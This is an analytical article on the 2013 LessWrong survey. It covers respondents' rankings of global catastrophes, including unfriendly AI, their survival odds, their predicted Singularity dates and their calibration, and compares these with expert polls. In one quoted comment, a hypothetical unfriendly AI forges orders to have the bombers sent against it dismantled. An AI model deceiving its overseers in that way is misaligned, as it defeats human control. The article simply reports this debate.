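# The 2013 LessWrong Survey: What Respondents Said About AI Risk and the Singularity

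## The survey, its author and the people who answered

The LessWrong census is a voluntary online survey of people who read LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. Scott Alexander, one of the forum's most popular writers, first ran it in 2009 and did so again in 2011, 2012 and 2013. The 2013 edition received 1,636 responses, more than any earlier edition. Most of the questions were about the respondents themselves, including their age, work, politics, religion and love lives. A few were about the future, including which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, how likely it was that no such disaster would happen, and what year the Singularity would arrive.

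### Why a forum on rationality asked about AI

LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2006. According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009 as a test site where only administrators could post, and it opened to other writers on 5 March. *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), a post on Alexander's blog, uses roughly that date as the site's birthday. An entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes LessWrong's aim as improving "epistemic and instrumental rationality", which means helping people hold truer beliefs and get more of what they want.

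*A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) traces the community to a series of daily essays by Yudkowsky, originally known as the Sequences, which attracted a large group of readers and writers. The essays deal mostly with cognitive biases and with how to change one's mind in proportion to the evidence.

Yudkowsky also brought an interest in AI to LessWrong, which was officially a forum about thinking clearly. Long before it began, he had helped to found the Singularity Institute, a small research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky thought that people reasoned badly about machines smarter than themselves, and that they would need better habits of thought before they could judge the danger. He also hoped that some of the readers who acquired those habits would give money to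 the institute.

By the 2013 survey, Yudkowsky was writing mostly fiction, chiefly *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel that brought many new readers to the forum. Alexander had started his own blog, *Slate Star Codex*, in February 2013. He is a psychiatrist who writes under his first and middle names. On LessWrong he used another pen name, Yvain, and signed the survey with it, although the forum now lists those posts under Scott Alexander.

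### The terms in the questions

The community used "unfriendly AI" to mean a very capable AI whose goals are incompatible with human welfare. Such an AI need not be malicious. It could destroy people as a side effect of skillfully pursuing an unrelated goal, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

The Singularity is a predicted break in history caused by smarter-than-human intelligence. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council places it at the moment when digital systems surpass human intelligence and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones. Other people use the word more loosely, for any period when technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee the outcome. Respondents interpreted the word in several ways, which makes their predicted dates less reliable.

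The survey defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Just over seven billion people were alive in 2013, so such an event could leave up to about 700 million survivors. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of what humanity could have become. A plague that killed 95% of the population would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt everything within a few centuries. A stable worldwide tyranny could be existential without meeting the survey's definition, since it could permanently limit humanity's future while killing comparatively few people.

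Both terms concern what people have reason to fear at the time, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the first atomic bomb test as an example. Beforehand, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the outcome out with the knowledge they had. The census asked for probabilities in the same sense, as respondents' own degrees of belief, and there were no past frequencies to check them against.

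### How Alexander made and ran the survey

According to the timestamps on LessWrong's *Surveys* page, Alexander asked for changes on 5 November 2013, opened the survey on 22 November and posted the results on 19 January 2014. These dates are in universal time; in the United States it was still the evening of 18 January when he posted the results. The survey stayed open for 40 days, until the last minute of 31 December, Pacific time.

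The call for changes, *2013 Census/Survey*, began from a draft identical to the 2012 questionnaire and gave readers a week to suggest small amendments, and they suggested many. Some wanted a closing date announced in advance, because people had put off the 2012 survey and missed it, and Alexander set one. Somebody pointed out that the question about donations should now name MIRI instead of the Singularity Institute. Others suggested questions about pets, typing speed and beards.

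Alexander was reluctant to reword old questions. While preparing the 2012 edition, he explained that if the politics question changed, nobody could tell whether the readership had become more liberal since the last survey. By 2013 readers knew the rule, and one who wanted the political options rebalanced called the request pointless because it would break comparability. The rule is sound for tracking opinion over time, but it also keeps badly worded questions in the survey. Alexander made some exceptions. For the 2012 edition he was willing to align the question on moral views with a well-known survey of philosophers, and he promised to fix the Singularity question, though a reader of the 2013 draft still found it ill-defined. In 2013 he divided the Christian denominations more finely at a reader's request.

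Alexander collected the answers with Google Forms, and his statistics software could not deal effectively with questions that let respondents tick several boxes. Readers had posted spreadsheet formulas and code to help with this before the 2012 survey, but the 2013 form still left such questions out. Respondents therefore had to name a single disaster in the catastrophe question, even if they thought two were about equally likely. One respondent wanted checkboxes for this question in particular, arguing that the relative likelihood of disasters is hard to judge.

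The main part of the survey took ten or fifteen minutes, and many optional questions followed. Respondents could leave any question blank, so the number of answers varies by question. For example, 1,558 people gave their age, but only 910 gave their income. There were small incentives to take part. By custom, anyone who commented that they had finished received upvotes, and the form ended with a raffle for up to $60. The raffle was a puzzle about cooperation in which a selfish choice quadrupled a respondent's chance of winning. One respondent objected that the raffle rewarded people for submitting the form more than once, and another reported accidentally submitting it several times on a phone.

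Ozy, a collaborator identified in the results only by that name, helped with the data processing and statistics. Ozy computed correlations between all the numerical answers and reported those that were significant at the 0.001 level. Alexander was not keen on trawling the data like this, but the strict threshold made it tolerable, since only about 0.8 of the roughly 800 correlations should pass by chance alone. The threshold does not protect against errors from misread questions or an unrepresentative sample.

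Alexander also released the raw data of the 1,480 respondents who agreed to it, a little over 90% of the total. He removed the submission times because many people had announced in the comments that they had just finished the survey, and a timestamp would have identified them. Anyone can recount the answers in the public file, but the totals will not match the published ones exactly because 156 people are missing. Without timestamps, nobody else can test whether early respondents differed from late ones.

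### Who answered

The median respondent was 25 years old, and half of those who gave an age were between 22 and 31. The table shows other characteristics as shares of all 1,636 respondents.

| Characteristic | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,453 | 88.8% |
| Living in the United States | 895 | 54.7% |
| Student | 661 | 40.4% |
| Profession: practical computing | 505 | 30.9% |
| Profession: academic computer science other than AI | 107 | 6.5% |
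| Profession: AI | 47 | 2.9% |
| Reads the forum but never posts or comments | 805 | 49.2% |
| Has read all the Sequences | 419 | 25.6% |
| Found the forum through the Harry Potter novel | 400 | 24.4% |
| Calls themselves an effective altruist | 468 | 28.6% |

About four in ten respondents worked in computing or studied it, but only 47 of them were in AI. The group probably had less expertise than even that number suggests. Only 38 people left the profession question blank although 661 were students, so many students must have entered their field of study, and some of the 47 may have been undergraduates. Across all fields, 90 respondents held a PhD.

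Many respondents had only loose ties to the community. Eighty per cent never met other members in person, and the median respondent spent ten minutes a day on the site. At least three quarters of those who answered the question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, in the past year. The average gift was still $307 because a few people gave a lot.

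Besides the quarter of respondents who had read all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, 13.8% said they had read about three quarters of them and 16.6% about half, while 7.3% had never heard of them. How much respondents had read is less certain than the table suggests, because the published counts for this question add up to only 1,306 people, including those who gave no answer. About 330 people are missing, most likely because the post omits one of the answer options, perhaps the one for people who had read just a few of the essays.

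### A large sample that chose itself

The respondents were self-selected. Alexander invited everyone who saw the announcement, including lurkers, and one respondent had discovered the site only fifteen minutes earlier. Nobody, including Alexander, knew how many people read LessWrong, so the response rate cannot be calculated. Surveys of AI researchers usually start from a list, such as authors at a conference, so their organisers can at least count the people who did not respond.

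Having 1,636 responses does not make the survey's percentages accurate for the whole readership. In a random sample of that size, a percentage would lie within about 2.4 points of the true one 19 times out of 20, but that calculation assumes that every reader was equally likely to answer, and there is no reason to believe that here. Suppose a hypothetical forum has 10,000 readers, 2,000 of whom worry about AI. If 20% of the worried readers and 10% of the rest fill in the form, the organiser receives 400 answers from the first group and 800 from the second, and concludes that a third of the readership is worried, when the true share is a fifth. If a longer campaign doubles both response rates, the organiser receives 2,400 answers and the margin of error shrinks, but the result is still a third.

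Leaving the form open for longer added few answers. Of the 1,636 answers, 1,506 arrived in the first 23 days, around 65 a day, and the other 130 arrived over the remaining 17 days, fewer than eight a day. Alexander observed in *2014 Survey Results* that answers tend to trail off in this way. By the middle of December, the survey had probably reached most of the people inclined to take it, though not necessarily most of the readers.

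Calling the LessWrong survey a "census" could suggest that it had no sampling problem, since a true census counts everybody. The same issue arose when effective altruists surveyed their own movement. A critic of *The 2014 survey of effective altruists results and analysis* understood the original plan as an attempt to avoid sampling by reaching the whole population, and asked when a voluntary survey had ever captured 90% of its target. Because LessWrong put that survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, did not email it out, the critic expected LessWrong readers to be heavily over-represented. The LessWrong census had a milder form of this problem, since people who visited the site every few months were more likely to miss it than people who visited daily.

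It is hard to tell which way this pushed the answers about AI. Readers who took AI risk seriously may have felt more attached to the forum and been more willing to spend fifteen minutes on its survey, which would inflate their share of the responses. The large number of lurkers suggests that the survey also reached people with weaker commitments, though lurkers may well have made up far more than half of the actual readership.

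LessWrong readers had gathered around a writer known for warning about AI, and many had learned the arguments from the same essays. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached a view separately, and this would be true even if the survey had sampled the readers perfectly. The 2013 survey recorded the opinion of an interested community that included a few dozen people who worked on AI or studied it.

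## Which catastrophe respondents thought likeliest, and where AI ranked

When respondents to the 2013 survey chose the disaster most likely to kill nearly everyone, bioengineered pandemics came first by a wide margin. Environmental collapse was second and unfriendly AI third, only 18 answers behind it.

### The catastrophe-choice question

Respondents chose the disaster they thought "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100. Alexander printed that wording with the 2012 results, and the 2013 draft evidently kept it, because a reader of *2013 Census/Survey* complained that "greater than 90%" sounded odd and suggested "more". The same sentence appears in the 2016 edition.

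| Disaster | Share of all 1,636 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 22.8% | 374 |
| Environmental collapse (global warming counts here) | 15.3% | 251 |
| Unfriendly AI | 14.2% | 233 |
| Nuclear war | 12.8% | 210 |
| Economic or political collapse | 10.7% | 175 |
| Natural pandemic | 8.8% | 145 |
| Asteroid strike | 3.9% | 65 |
| Nanotech or grey goo | 3.5% | 57 |
| No answer | 6.0% | 99 |

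"Grey goo" means microscopic machines that copy themselves out of control and consume everything around them. The counts add up to 1,609, which leaves 27 people unaccounted for. They probably ticked "other", an option that 35 people chose in 2016. About 15% of those who named a disaster chose AI.

The ranking depends partly on how Alexander divided the options. He split pandemics into two categories, which together received 519 answers, almost a third of all respondents and more than twice as many as environmental collapse. One reader made this point about the 2013 results, and another had made it a year earlier and wondered whether the forum was discussing the wrong risks. Second, third and fourth place are also close, with only 41 answers separating environmental collapse from nuclear war, so a slightly different turnout could have reordered them.

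The technological options also overlap. A plague that terrorists designed with an AI's help, for example, would fit two of them. In the comments on the 2013 results, one person asked those who had chosen AI why they did not fear nanotechnology or biotechnology more. The commenter argued that hostile humans could use simpler AI tools to develop those technologies and do the damage long before anyone built a fully general AI. Someone replied that accidental grey goo would be easier to stop than an unfriendly AI. Runaway machines would stop when they ran out of the fuel or refined metal their designer had planned for, and a radio warning would travel faster than they could, so bombers could burn them out. An unfriendly AI would have foreseen the bombers and forged orders to take them apart for maintenance. This is a reason to fear an intelligent opponent more than an accident, but it doesn't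 address the point about hostile humans.

### The survival question and its label

Respondents could name one disaster as the most likely while thinking all of them very unlikely. The survival question measured their overall level of worry by asking for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. The 1,502 answers had a mean of 72.9%, a median of 80%, and lower and upper quartiles of 60% and 95%. Alexander's results label these figures "P(Global catastrophic risk)", which wrongly suggests that they are the probability of such a catastrophe.

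The typical respondent almost certainly meant an 80% chance of avoiding a global catastrophe, not of one happening. The results give only the question's label, so the exact 2013 wording has to be inferred, but the evidence is good. A respondent who had just filled in the form complained that the question asked for the probability of *no* global catastrophe, the reverse of its title. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander described the item as the chance that humanity "will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe", and in 2012 he labelled it "No catastrophic risk". The 2013 draft began as a copy of the 2012 form.

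*2016 lesswrong diaspora survey analysis part four politics 2*, a results post for that year's survey, gives the question in full. It asks for the probability that the human race will reach 2100 "without any catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of humanity". In 2013, respondents quoted several of the neighbouring questions in comments, including those on God, revealed religion and global warming, and the 2016 versions match them word for word. The median answer was 80 in 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2016. If the 2013 question had asked for the chance of a catastrophe instead, the typical estimate of the danger would have jumped from 20% to 80% in one year and then dropped back.

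On this reading, the median respondent put the risk of a global catastrophe at 20%. A quarter put it at 5% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The mean was about 27%, but it is less reliable than the median. The respondent who noticed the contradictory title suspected that a few people would read only the title and answer backwards. If one person in twenty thought the risk was 20% but typed 20 instead of 80, the mean risk would rise by three points, while the median would hardly move.

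### Correlations with the sign reversed

Alexander and Ozy also seem to have been misled by the label when they commented on the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. Answers to the survival question correlated at −.109 with the probability that somebody now alive will reach the age of 1,000, and at −.103 with the probability that our universe is a simulation. These negative values mean that people who gave higher probabilities for those two ideas tended to give lower probabilities of survival. Yet Alexander and Ozy wrote that people with this cluster of "weird beliefs" were, oddly, "slightly less likely to believe in global catastrophic risk".

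However, a high answer to the survival question meant safety, so the sign has to be reversed. Believers in life extension and in the simulation hypothesis thought a catastrophe slightly *more* likely. This reading makes more sense, because someone who expects very powerful technology may expect it to bring both thousand-year lives and new ways to kill people. It also agrees with the 2012 results, in which Alexander placed catastrophic risk in the same science-fiction cluster as life extension and simulation.

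Correcting the sign also reverses two other findings in the 2013 commentary. Alexander and Ozy wrote that people who believed in catastrophic risk were less likely to believe in a "great stagnation", the thesis that technological and economic progress has slowed down, and guessed that this was because catastrophes rely on new inventions. In fact, people who expected humanity to survive were less likely to believe in the stagnation (−.110), so the pattern they were trying to explain did not exist. Alexander and Ozy also found it bizarre that tall people believed more in catastrophe, but tall people were slightly more hopeful (.101).

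In 2013, people who were confident that humans are warming the planet gave humanity better odds of survival (a correlation of .156). In 2011, however, Alexander had reported that believers in warming saw more existential risk. Opinion may have shifted, or Alexander may have misread the sign of the correlation in 2011 as well.

None of these relationships is strong. A correlation of −.109 means that one answer accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Ozy's figures also come from slightly different data than Alexander's, since this correlation covers 1,513 people and Alexander counted only 1,502 answers to the survival question.

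### Why the shares give no probability of an AI catastrophe

The two questions can't be combined to estimate how likely respondents thought an AI catastrophe was. Multiplying the typical risk of 20% by the roughly 15% of people who chose AI gives 3%, but a first choice shows only which disaster a person ranked highest, not how much likelier they thought it was than the others.

As a simplified example of how much this leaves open, suppose that every respondent puts the total risk at 20%, that exactly one of the eight listed disasters would be the cause, and that 15% of respondents choose AI.

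- **Lowest average.** The people who choose AI must give it at least as much probability as any other disaster. The least they can give it is an even share, 20% ÷ 8 = 2.5%. Everyone else can give it zero. The average is 0.15 × 2.5%, or about 0.4%.
- **Highest average.** The people who choose AI can give it the whole 20%. Everyone else has to rank some other disaster at least as high, so AI can have at most half of their total, which is 10%. The average is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 10% = 11.5%.

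The same 15% is therefore compatible with AI making up less than a fiftieth of the total risk or more than half of it. At the upper end, AI would be a close second for everyone who chose another catastrophe.

Respondents disagreed widely about the total probability of catastrophe, but the table counts them equally, whether they gave humanity a 99% or a 50% chance of avoiding one. The disasters can also overlap. One respondent complained about having to pick a single cause when the causes depend on each other, as they would if an economic collapse led to a nuclear war. To learn how likely respondents thought an AI catastrophe was, Alexander would have had to ask for that probability directly.

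### The argument over AI's low share

Readers began arguing about the low figure for AI in the comments on the 2011 results. One of them thought it looked bad for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In the 2011 survey, 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences, but only 16.5% chose unfriendly AI as the likeliest catastrophe. The commenter wondered whether the issue was too hard for most people to grasp, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether the respondents were right. In 2013, 39% had read that much of the Sequences and 14% chose AI.

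Several readers replied that there was little to explain, because the question asked for the *most likely* disaster and the critic had read the answers as the *most worrying* ones. One reader pointed out that a person who thought unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war, but a thousand times as bad, could answer "nuclear war" and still spend all their spare time on AI. Such a difference in severity is plausible, because survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, while a hostile AI might leave no survivors.

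Another reader thought that worry should also depend on whether anyone can do something about a risk. An altruist has little reason to worry about a danger that is inevitable, or one that sensible people with plenty of money are already working on. A smaller danger that everyone neglects may deserve more attention. By that standard, someone could support the institute because so few other people were working on AI.

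Readers also argued that a *friendly* AI, one whose goals are compatible with human welfare, might be the best defence against all the other disasters. One person objected that an AI powerful enough to save everyone would also be dangerous enough to be a major threat. Somebody replied with a hypothetical case in which other disasters will certainly kill everyone in 2100 unless a friendly AI arrives first, and friendly AI is no harder to build than the unfriendly kind. In that case, building a friendly AI is the only way to survive, even though something other than AI would kill everyone if nobody built one. The objector conceded the point. Another reader added that if friendly AI is 50 years away and a plague could come in 10 or 20, some people should work on plagues directly.

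The 2100 deadline offers an even simpler explanation. One commenter expected AI of either kind to arrive well after that date, and so had good reason to name something else. Others said that nuclear weapons or a bioweapon might well cause a catastrophe before AI did, or that AI still needed a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict, while an engineered plague might be possible soon. The deadline probably affected answers in 2013 too, since half the people who gave a year for the Singularity put it in 2089 or later, which left little or no time for AI to cause a catastrophe before 2100.

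Given this wording, a reader could accept everything the institute said about AI and still choose a pandemic. That doesn't show how many readers did so, and poor communication could still have played a part. One commenter on *2011 Survey Results* offered some relevant evidence by combining respondents' karma (the points other users award for posts and comments), how much of the Sequences they had read, and how long they had been around into a measure of attachment to the forum. Among 822 respondents, those with stronger ties were more likely to choose unfriendly AI and gave humanity lower odds of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe.

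Two explanations fit that result equally well. The arguments may have persuaded people who spent enough time with them, which many respondents had not done, or people who found the arguments silly may have stopped visiting the site. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because the people who left didn't answer it.

One reader replied to the critic that if the figures had been reversed and 83.5% of respondents had chosen AI, outsiders would probably have taken it as proof that the community had succumbed to groupthink. A critic who would count either result against the institute is applying an unfair test and learns nothing from the survey, since a low share would mean that the institute had failed to convince its own readers and a high share would mean that it had brainwashed them.

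Another commenter had expected LessWrong readers to exaggerate the danger from AI, since worry about AI was part of the reason the site existed. The low share of respondents who thought AI the likeliest catastrophe made this commenter less suspicious, but some suspicion remained because there was still no reason to expect a bias in the opposite direction. The result is evidence that LessWrong readers don't all repeat Yudkowsky's opinion. It is much weaker evidence about whether they exaggerate the danger, since readers who all ranked AI a close second could have been exaggerating just as badly.

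### Donations to MIRI and CFAR

Donations may be a better sign of concern than survey answers, since giving money takes more commitment than ticking a box. At least three quarters of the 1,191 people who answered had given nothing to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), although the average was $307. Self-described effective altruists gave $800 on average, and everyone else gave $53.

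The gifts total roughly $366,000, about a quarter of all the charitable giving that respondents reported. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the answers spread around the mean, was $4,205, nearly fourteen times the mean. One more gift of $100,000 would have raised the mean by about $84, so the mean is a poor guide to what the typical reader gave.

The zeros are also weak evidence of what the typical reader feared, because many respondents were students and most gave very little to any cause. In *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, the writer Gwern pooled two editions of the survey and found that the median respondent gave $50 a year to all charities combined. Giving rose with income and was about 9% higher for each additional year of age. Alexander, quoted in the same analysis, recalled once being the sort of person who wrote enthusiastically about giving and reported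 $0 on the survey.

The question also combined donations to two organisations with different purposes. CFAR taught reasoning skills, and a grateful workshop participant could have donated without thinking about AI. A separate question asked about donations to other charities that work on existential risk, and the average was only $6. A reader had suggested that question, and another had warned that the proposed wording was ambiguous because a gift to a malaria charity might count if the donor believed it reduced existential risk.

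People who feared AI may also have doubted MIRI, which concentrated on mathematical research. One respondent wanted more attention to the social and human side of the problem and wrote of friendly AI, "I don't see what maths proofs have to offer here."

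## When respondents expected the Singularity

The median answer to the Singularity-year question in 2013 was 2089, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2060 to 2150. These figures come from the 1,195 people who named a year, minus a few whose answers Alexander threw out as absurd. The other 441 respondents, 27% of the total, left the question blank.

### The wording of the question

The 2013 results label the question "Singularity year" without giving its wording. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* prints the 2016 question in full. It begins "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" and asks for the year that the Singularity is equally likely to fall before or after, "conditional on the Singularity occurring". Respondents who thought a Singularity too unlikely to consider even as a hypothesis could leave the box blank.

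The 2013 question was probably the same as the 2016 version or very close to it. In 2011 Alexander asked for the even-odds year without stating a condition. He promised to fix the question for 2012, and a reader who later compared the editions noted that the newest one made the condition explicit. The draft in *2013 Census/Survey* began as a copy of the 2012 form. One 2013 respondent also complained that the question started by asking when "the Singularity", with a capital S, would occur, as the 2016 version does.

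### Why the mean came out at 167 billion

Alexander published the results twice, before and after removing answers that lay in the past or had more than four digits.

| | All 1,195 answers | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 × 10¹¹ | 2150 |
| Standard deviation | 4.089 × 10¹² | 226 |
| Lower quartile | 2060 | 2060 |
| Median | 2090 | 2089 |
| Upper quartile | 2150 | 2150 |

The first mean for the Singularity was about 167 billion years from now. Alexander blamed respondents who had filled the whole answer field with nines.

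The published figures suggest that two people's answers caused nearly all of the distortion in the mean and standard deviation. A mean of 1.67 × 10¹¹ across 1,195 answers implies a total of about 2 × 10¹⁴. Two answers of 99,999,999,999,999 (fourteen nines) would supply that total. They would also produce the published standard deviation of 4.089 × 10¹², even if everyone else had answered 2090. A single answer of 2 × 10¹⁴ would give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 5.8 × 10¹², and three equal answers with the same total would give about 3.3 × 10¹². Some other combinations would also fit, but two answers of fourteen nines is the simplest explanation.

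Two such answers shift the median by only one place in the ranked list, so the median is the better figure to quote. The mean is a poor summary even after the data are cleaned. A minority who expected the Singularity many centuries from now pulled it up to the upper quartile, so about three quarters of respondents gave a year no later than the mean.

Alexander's rule could also have removed sincere answers, such as the year 12,000. A reader of an earlier draft had pointed out that the Singularity has already happened on some definitions, and the rule also removed any past dates given for that reason. These removals matter little here because the whole clean-up moved the median by only one year.

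### Two readings of "an even chance"

Without the words "conditional on the Singularity occurring", people can read the question in two ways, and the answers can differ by centuries. For example, a respondent who sees a 30% chance of a Singularity by 2080, a 50% chance by 2300 and a 60% chance that it ever happens would answer 2080 if they assume it will occur and 2300 if they don't.

- **Conditional reading.** The respondent sets aside the 40% chance that there will never be a Singularity and splits the remaining 60% in half. Half of 60% is 30%, so the answer is 2080.
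- **Unconditional reading.** The respondent counts "never" together with "later" and looks for the year by which the total chance reaches 50%. The answer is 2300.

Let F(y) be the probability that the Singularity happens by year y, and p the probability that it ever happens. The conditional answer is the year when F(y) = p/2, and the unconditional answer is the year when F(y) = 1/2. Since p is at most 1, the conditional answer is never later than the unconditional one. The unconditional answer approaches infinity as p falls to 50%, and doesn't exist when p is below 50%.

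People read the 2011 version both ways. One respondent counted "never" with "later" while admitting that the literal wording suggested otherwise. Another answered 2350 despite thinking that a Singularity would probably never happen, which makes sense only on the conditional reading. A third put the overall chance slightly below 50% and didn't know how to answer, because leaving the question blank would have suggested much more certainty. A fourth worried that a single respondent who put the chance at 50.01% and took the unconditional reading could ruin the mean.

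The condition should have prevented most of this in 2013, if it was on the form. Anyone who overlooked the condition would have given a year that was too late, so this mistake could only have made the published median later.

The median of 2089 means that half of those who named a year thought that, if a Singularity happened, it was at least as likely to come by 2089 as after. It doesn't mean that half of LessWrong expected a Singularity by 2089, because the question asked respondents to assume that one would happen. Someone who thought a Singularity 99% likely and someone who thought it 1% likely could both answer 2089.

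### Why 441 people left it blank

A blank answer could mean that the respondent thought a Singularity was too unlikely to estimate a year for, found the question meaningless, had no idea of the year, or was tired of answering questions. A reader of the 2012 draft had anticipated this problem and suggested that people who considered a Singularity less than 50% likely should write "never" instead.

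Tiredness probably explains only a small part of the gap, and something about the Singularity question itself put people off. The survival question received 1,502 answers, so at least 307 people gave a probability for humanity's survival but no year for the Singularity. Other speculative questions also received more answers than the Singularity question, with 1,400 people estimating the chance that our universe is a simulation and 1,373 the chance that the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics is right.

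Some respondents found the word itself unclear. One left the question blank because it was ill-defined, but took it to mean an intelligence explosion and expected one to happen, with "no knowledge of the time at all really". Counting that blank as a "never" would reverse this person's opinion. Another respondent noted that the word had many meanings and also settled on an intelligence explosion, but did not say whether they had answered the question. The respondent who complained about the capital S thought the question was leading because it took the event for granted, and that people would give lower probabilities if Alexander first asked whether a singularity would occur at all.

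Even if all 441 respondents who left the question blank meant "never", the median answer for the whole group of 1,636 would still have been no later than 2150. If "never" counts as later than any date, the middle answer is the 818th earliest, which is about 68% of the way up the list of people who named a year. That falls between the list's median of 2089 and its upper quartile of 2150.

Some readers had also worried about anchoring, the tendency for people's guesses to move towards a number they have just seen. The catastrophe-choice question mentions 2100, and in 2011 it came before the Singularity question. One reader who saw a warning about this just before taking that year's survey tried hard to think of other years, but still typed 2100. Alexander changed the order after the first 104 responses and found no significant difference between the answers before and after. However, he used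 a t-test, which compares means, and a few enormous answers had made the 2011 mean useless too. Unless he removed those first, the test could easily have missed a real effect. In 2016 the most common answer was 2100, although people might choose such a round number without prompting.

### How well respondents judged their own knowledge

The 2013 survey included two tests of calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. In one, Alexander asked respondents to guess the population of Europe and give the probability that their guess was within 10% of the true figure. He used Wikipedia's figure of 739 million. He deleted 40 impossible-looking answers and converted others given in the wrong units. Of the remaining 1,457 respondents, 272 (18.7%) guessed within 10% of that figure.

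| Stated confidence | Share who were right |
|---|---|
| 0–5% | 7.7% |
| 6–15% | 12.4% |
| 16–25% | 15.1% |
| 26–35% | 18.4% |
| 36–45% | 20.6% |
| 46–55% | 15.4% |
| 56–65% | 16.5% |
| 66–75% | 21.2% |
| 76–85% | 36.4% |
| 86–95% | 48.6% |
| 96–100% | 100% |

People who were about 90% sure were right less than half the time. Between 16% and 75%, stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, and people who claimed a 70% chance of being right did barely better than those who claimed 40%. Only people who were virtually certain were right about as often as they claimed, and some of them may have already known the number. One respondent had looked it up the day before for an unrelated estimate.

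Experience on the forum didn't clearly help. Alexander separately analyzed 162 people who had read most or all of the Sequences and had more than 500 karma points. Those who were 86–95% confident were right two thirds of the time, which was better than the rest, but those who were 66–75% confident were right only 8.3% of the time. Some of these brackets held just two or three people, so the percentages vary widely. Alexander concluded that even these members, who should know better, don't.

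Part of the failure came from the question. The median guess was 500 million, close to the population of the European Union at the time, and several respondents realised afterwards that they had been thinking of the EU rather than Europe as a whole. Another had been very confident in an answer of 450 million, but later decided it was probably a half-remembered figure for the EU. Everyone also answered the same question, so their errors were not independent, and the 1,457 answers are much closer to a single test than to 1,457 tests. The same people might have looked well calibrated or even underconfident on a different question.

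The other test, though, suggests the overconfidence was real. Alexander asked respondents for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the percentage of people who cooperated in the prize raffle. The true figure was 71.6%. Only 346 of the 647 usable ranges, or 53.5%, contained it, when about 90% should have. Alexander added this question partway through the survey, so fewer people saw it. Respondents had to forecast the answer because others were still choosing whether to cooperate.

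Neither test shows whether 2089 was too early or too late. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, but respondents to the census gave only the middle of their range. If someone was 90% sure that a Singularity would come between 2050 and 2130, these results are a good reason to widen that range in either direction. They are also a reason to doubt extreme answers elsewhere in the survey, such as a 99% chance that humanity will avoid a global catastrophe.

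Good scores would not have shown that the Singularity dates were reliable either. People can learn to estimate populations by checking their guesses, but someone who predicts an event 75 years away will probably never find out whether they were right. The median guess can also be wrong, even for facts that anyone can look up. For Europe's population, it was about a third too low, and the true figure only just fell within the middle half of the guesses.

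### Expert polls from the same years

The closest comparisons are polls of specialists, but these were about human-level AI, not the Singularity. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, surveyed people at a conference in 2011. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts and reported the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One group was the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received the questions more than a year after the conference.

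The median expert in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. They put the chance of this development being "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

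LessWrong's median of 2089 was 40 or 50 years later than the experts' date for human-level AI. Much of the gap may come from the difference between the two events. For someone who thinks of the Singularity as an intelligence explosion, human-level AI is a step toward it, and the explosion could follow years or decades later. Adding the experts' upper limit of 30 years to their date for human-level AI gives 2070 to 2080, which is within 10 or 20 years of the LessWrong median. This comparison is rough, because medians from separate questions can't strictly be added.

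The wording makes the remaining difference look smaller than it is. An expert who gives even odds by 2045 has allowed for the possibility that human-level AI never arrives, but LessWrong respondents who followed the condition ignored that possibility. If Alexander had asked for unconditional dates, the LessWrong median would have been even later.

Müller and Bostrom also got a sense of how unsure each expert was, because they asked for the dates of both a 50% and a 90% chance. The quartiles of 2060 and 2150 in the LessWrong census measure only how much respondents disagreed with each other. Each respondent might have been certain of their year to within a decade or had hardly any idea.

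Respondents from LessWrong, a forum known for worrying about AI, gave later dates than the specialists did, but the specialists were not a neutral sample. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a comparison by a research group that studies AI forecasts, warns that several of the groups polled probably over-represent people who are optimistic about human-level AI arriving soon. People who attend a conference on the future of AI, like LessWrong readers, are likely to take the prospect seriously.

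In seven surveys that AI Impacts compared, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Three other surveys asked for a prediction without mentioning probabilities. Two had medians in the 2050s, and the third had a median of 2085, close to LessWrong's figure. The framing of a question can account for differences this large. In a large 2016 survey, different framings produced median dates for a 50% chance ranging from 2056 to at least 2106, a wider gap than the one between LessWrong and the experts.

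## How the answers changed between editions

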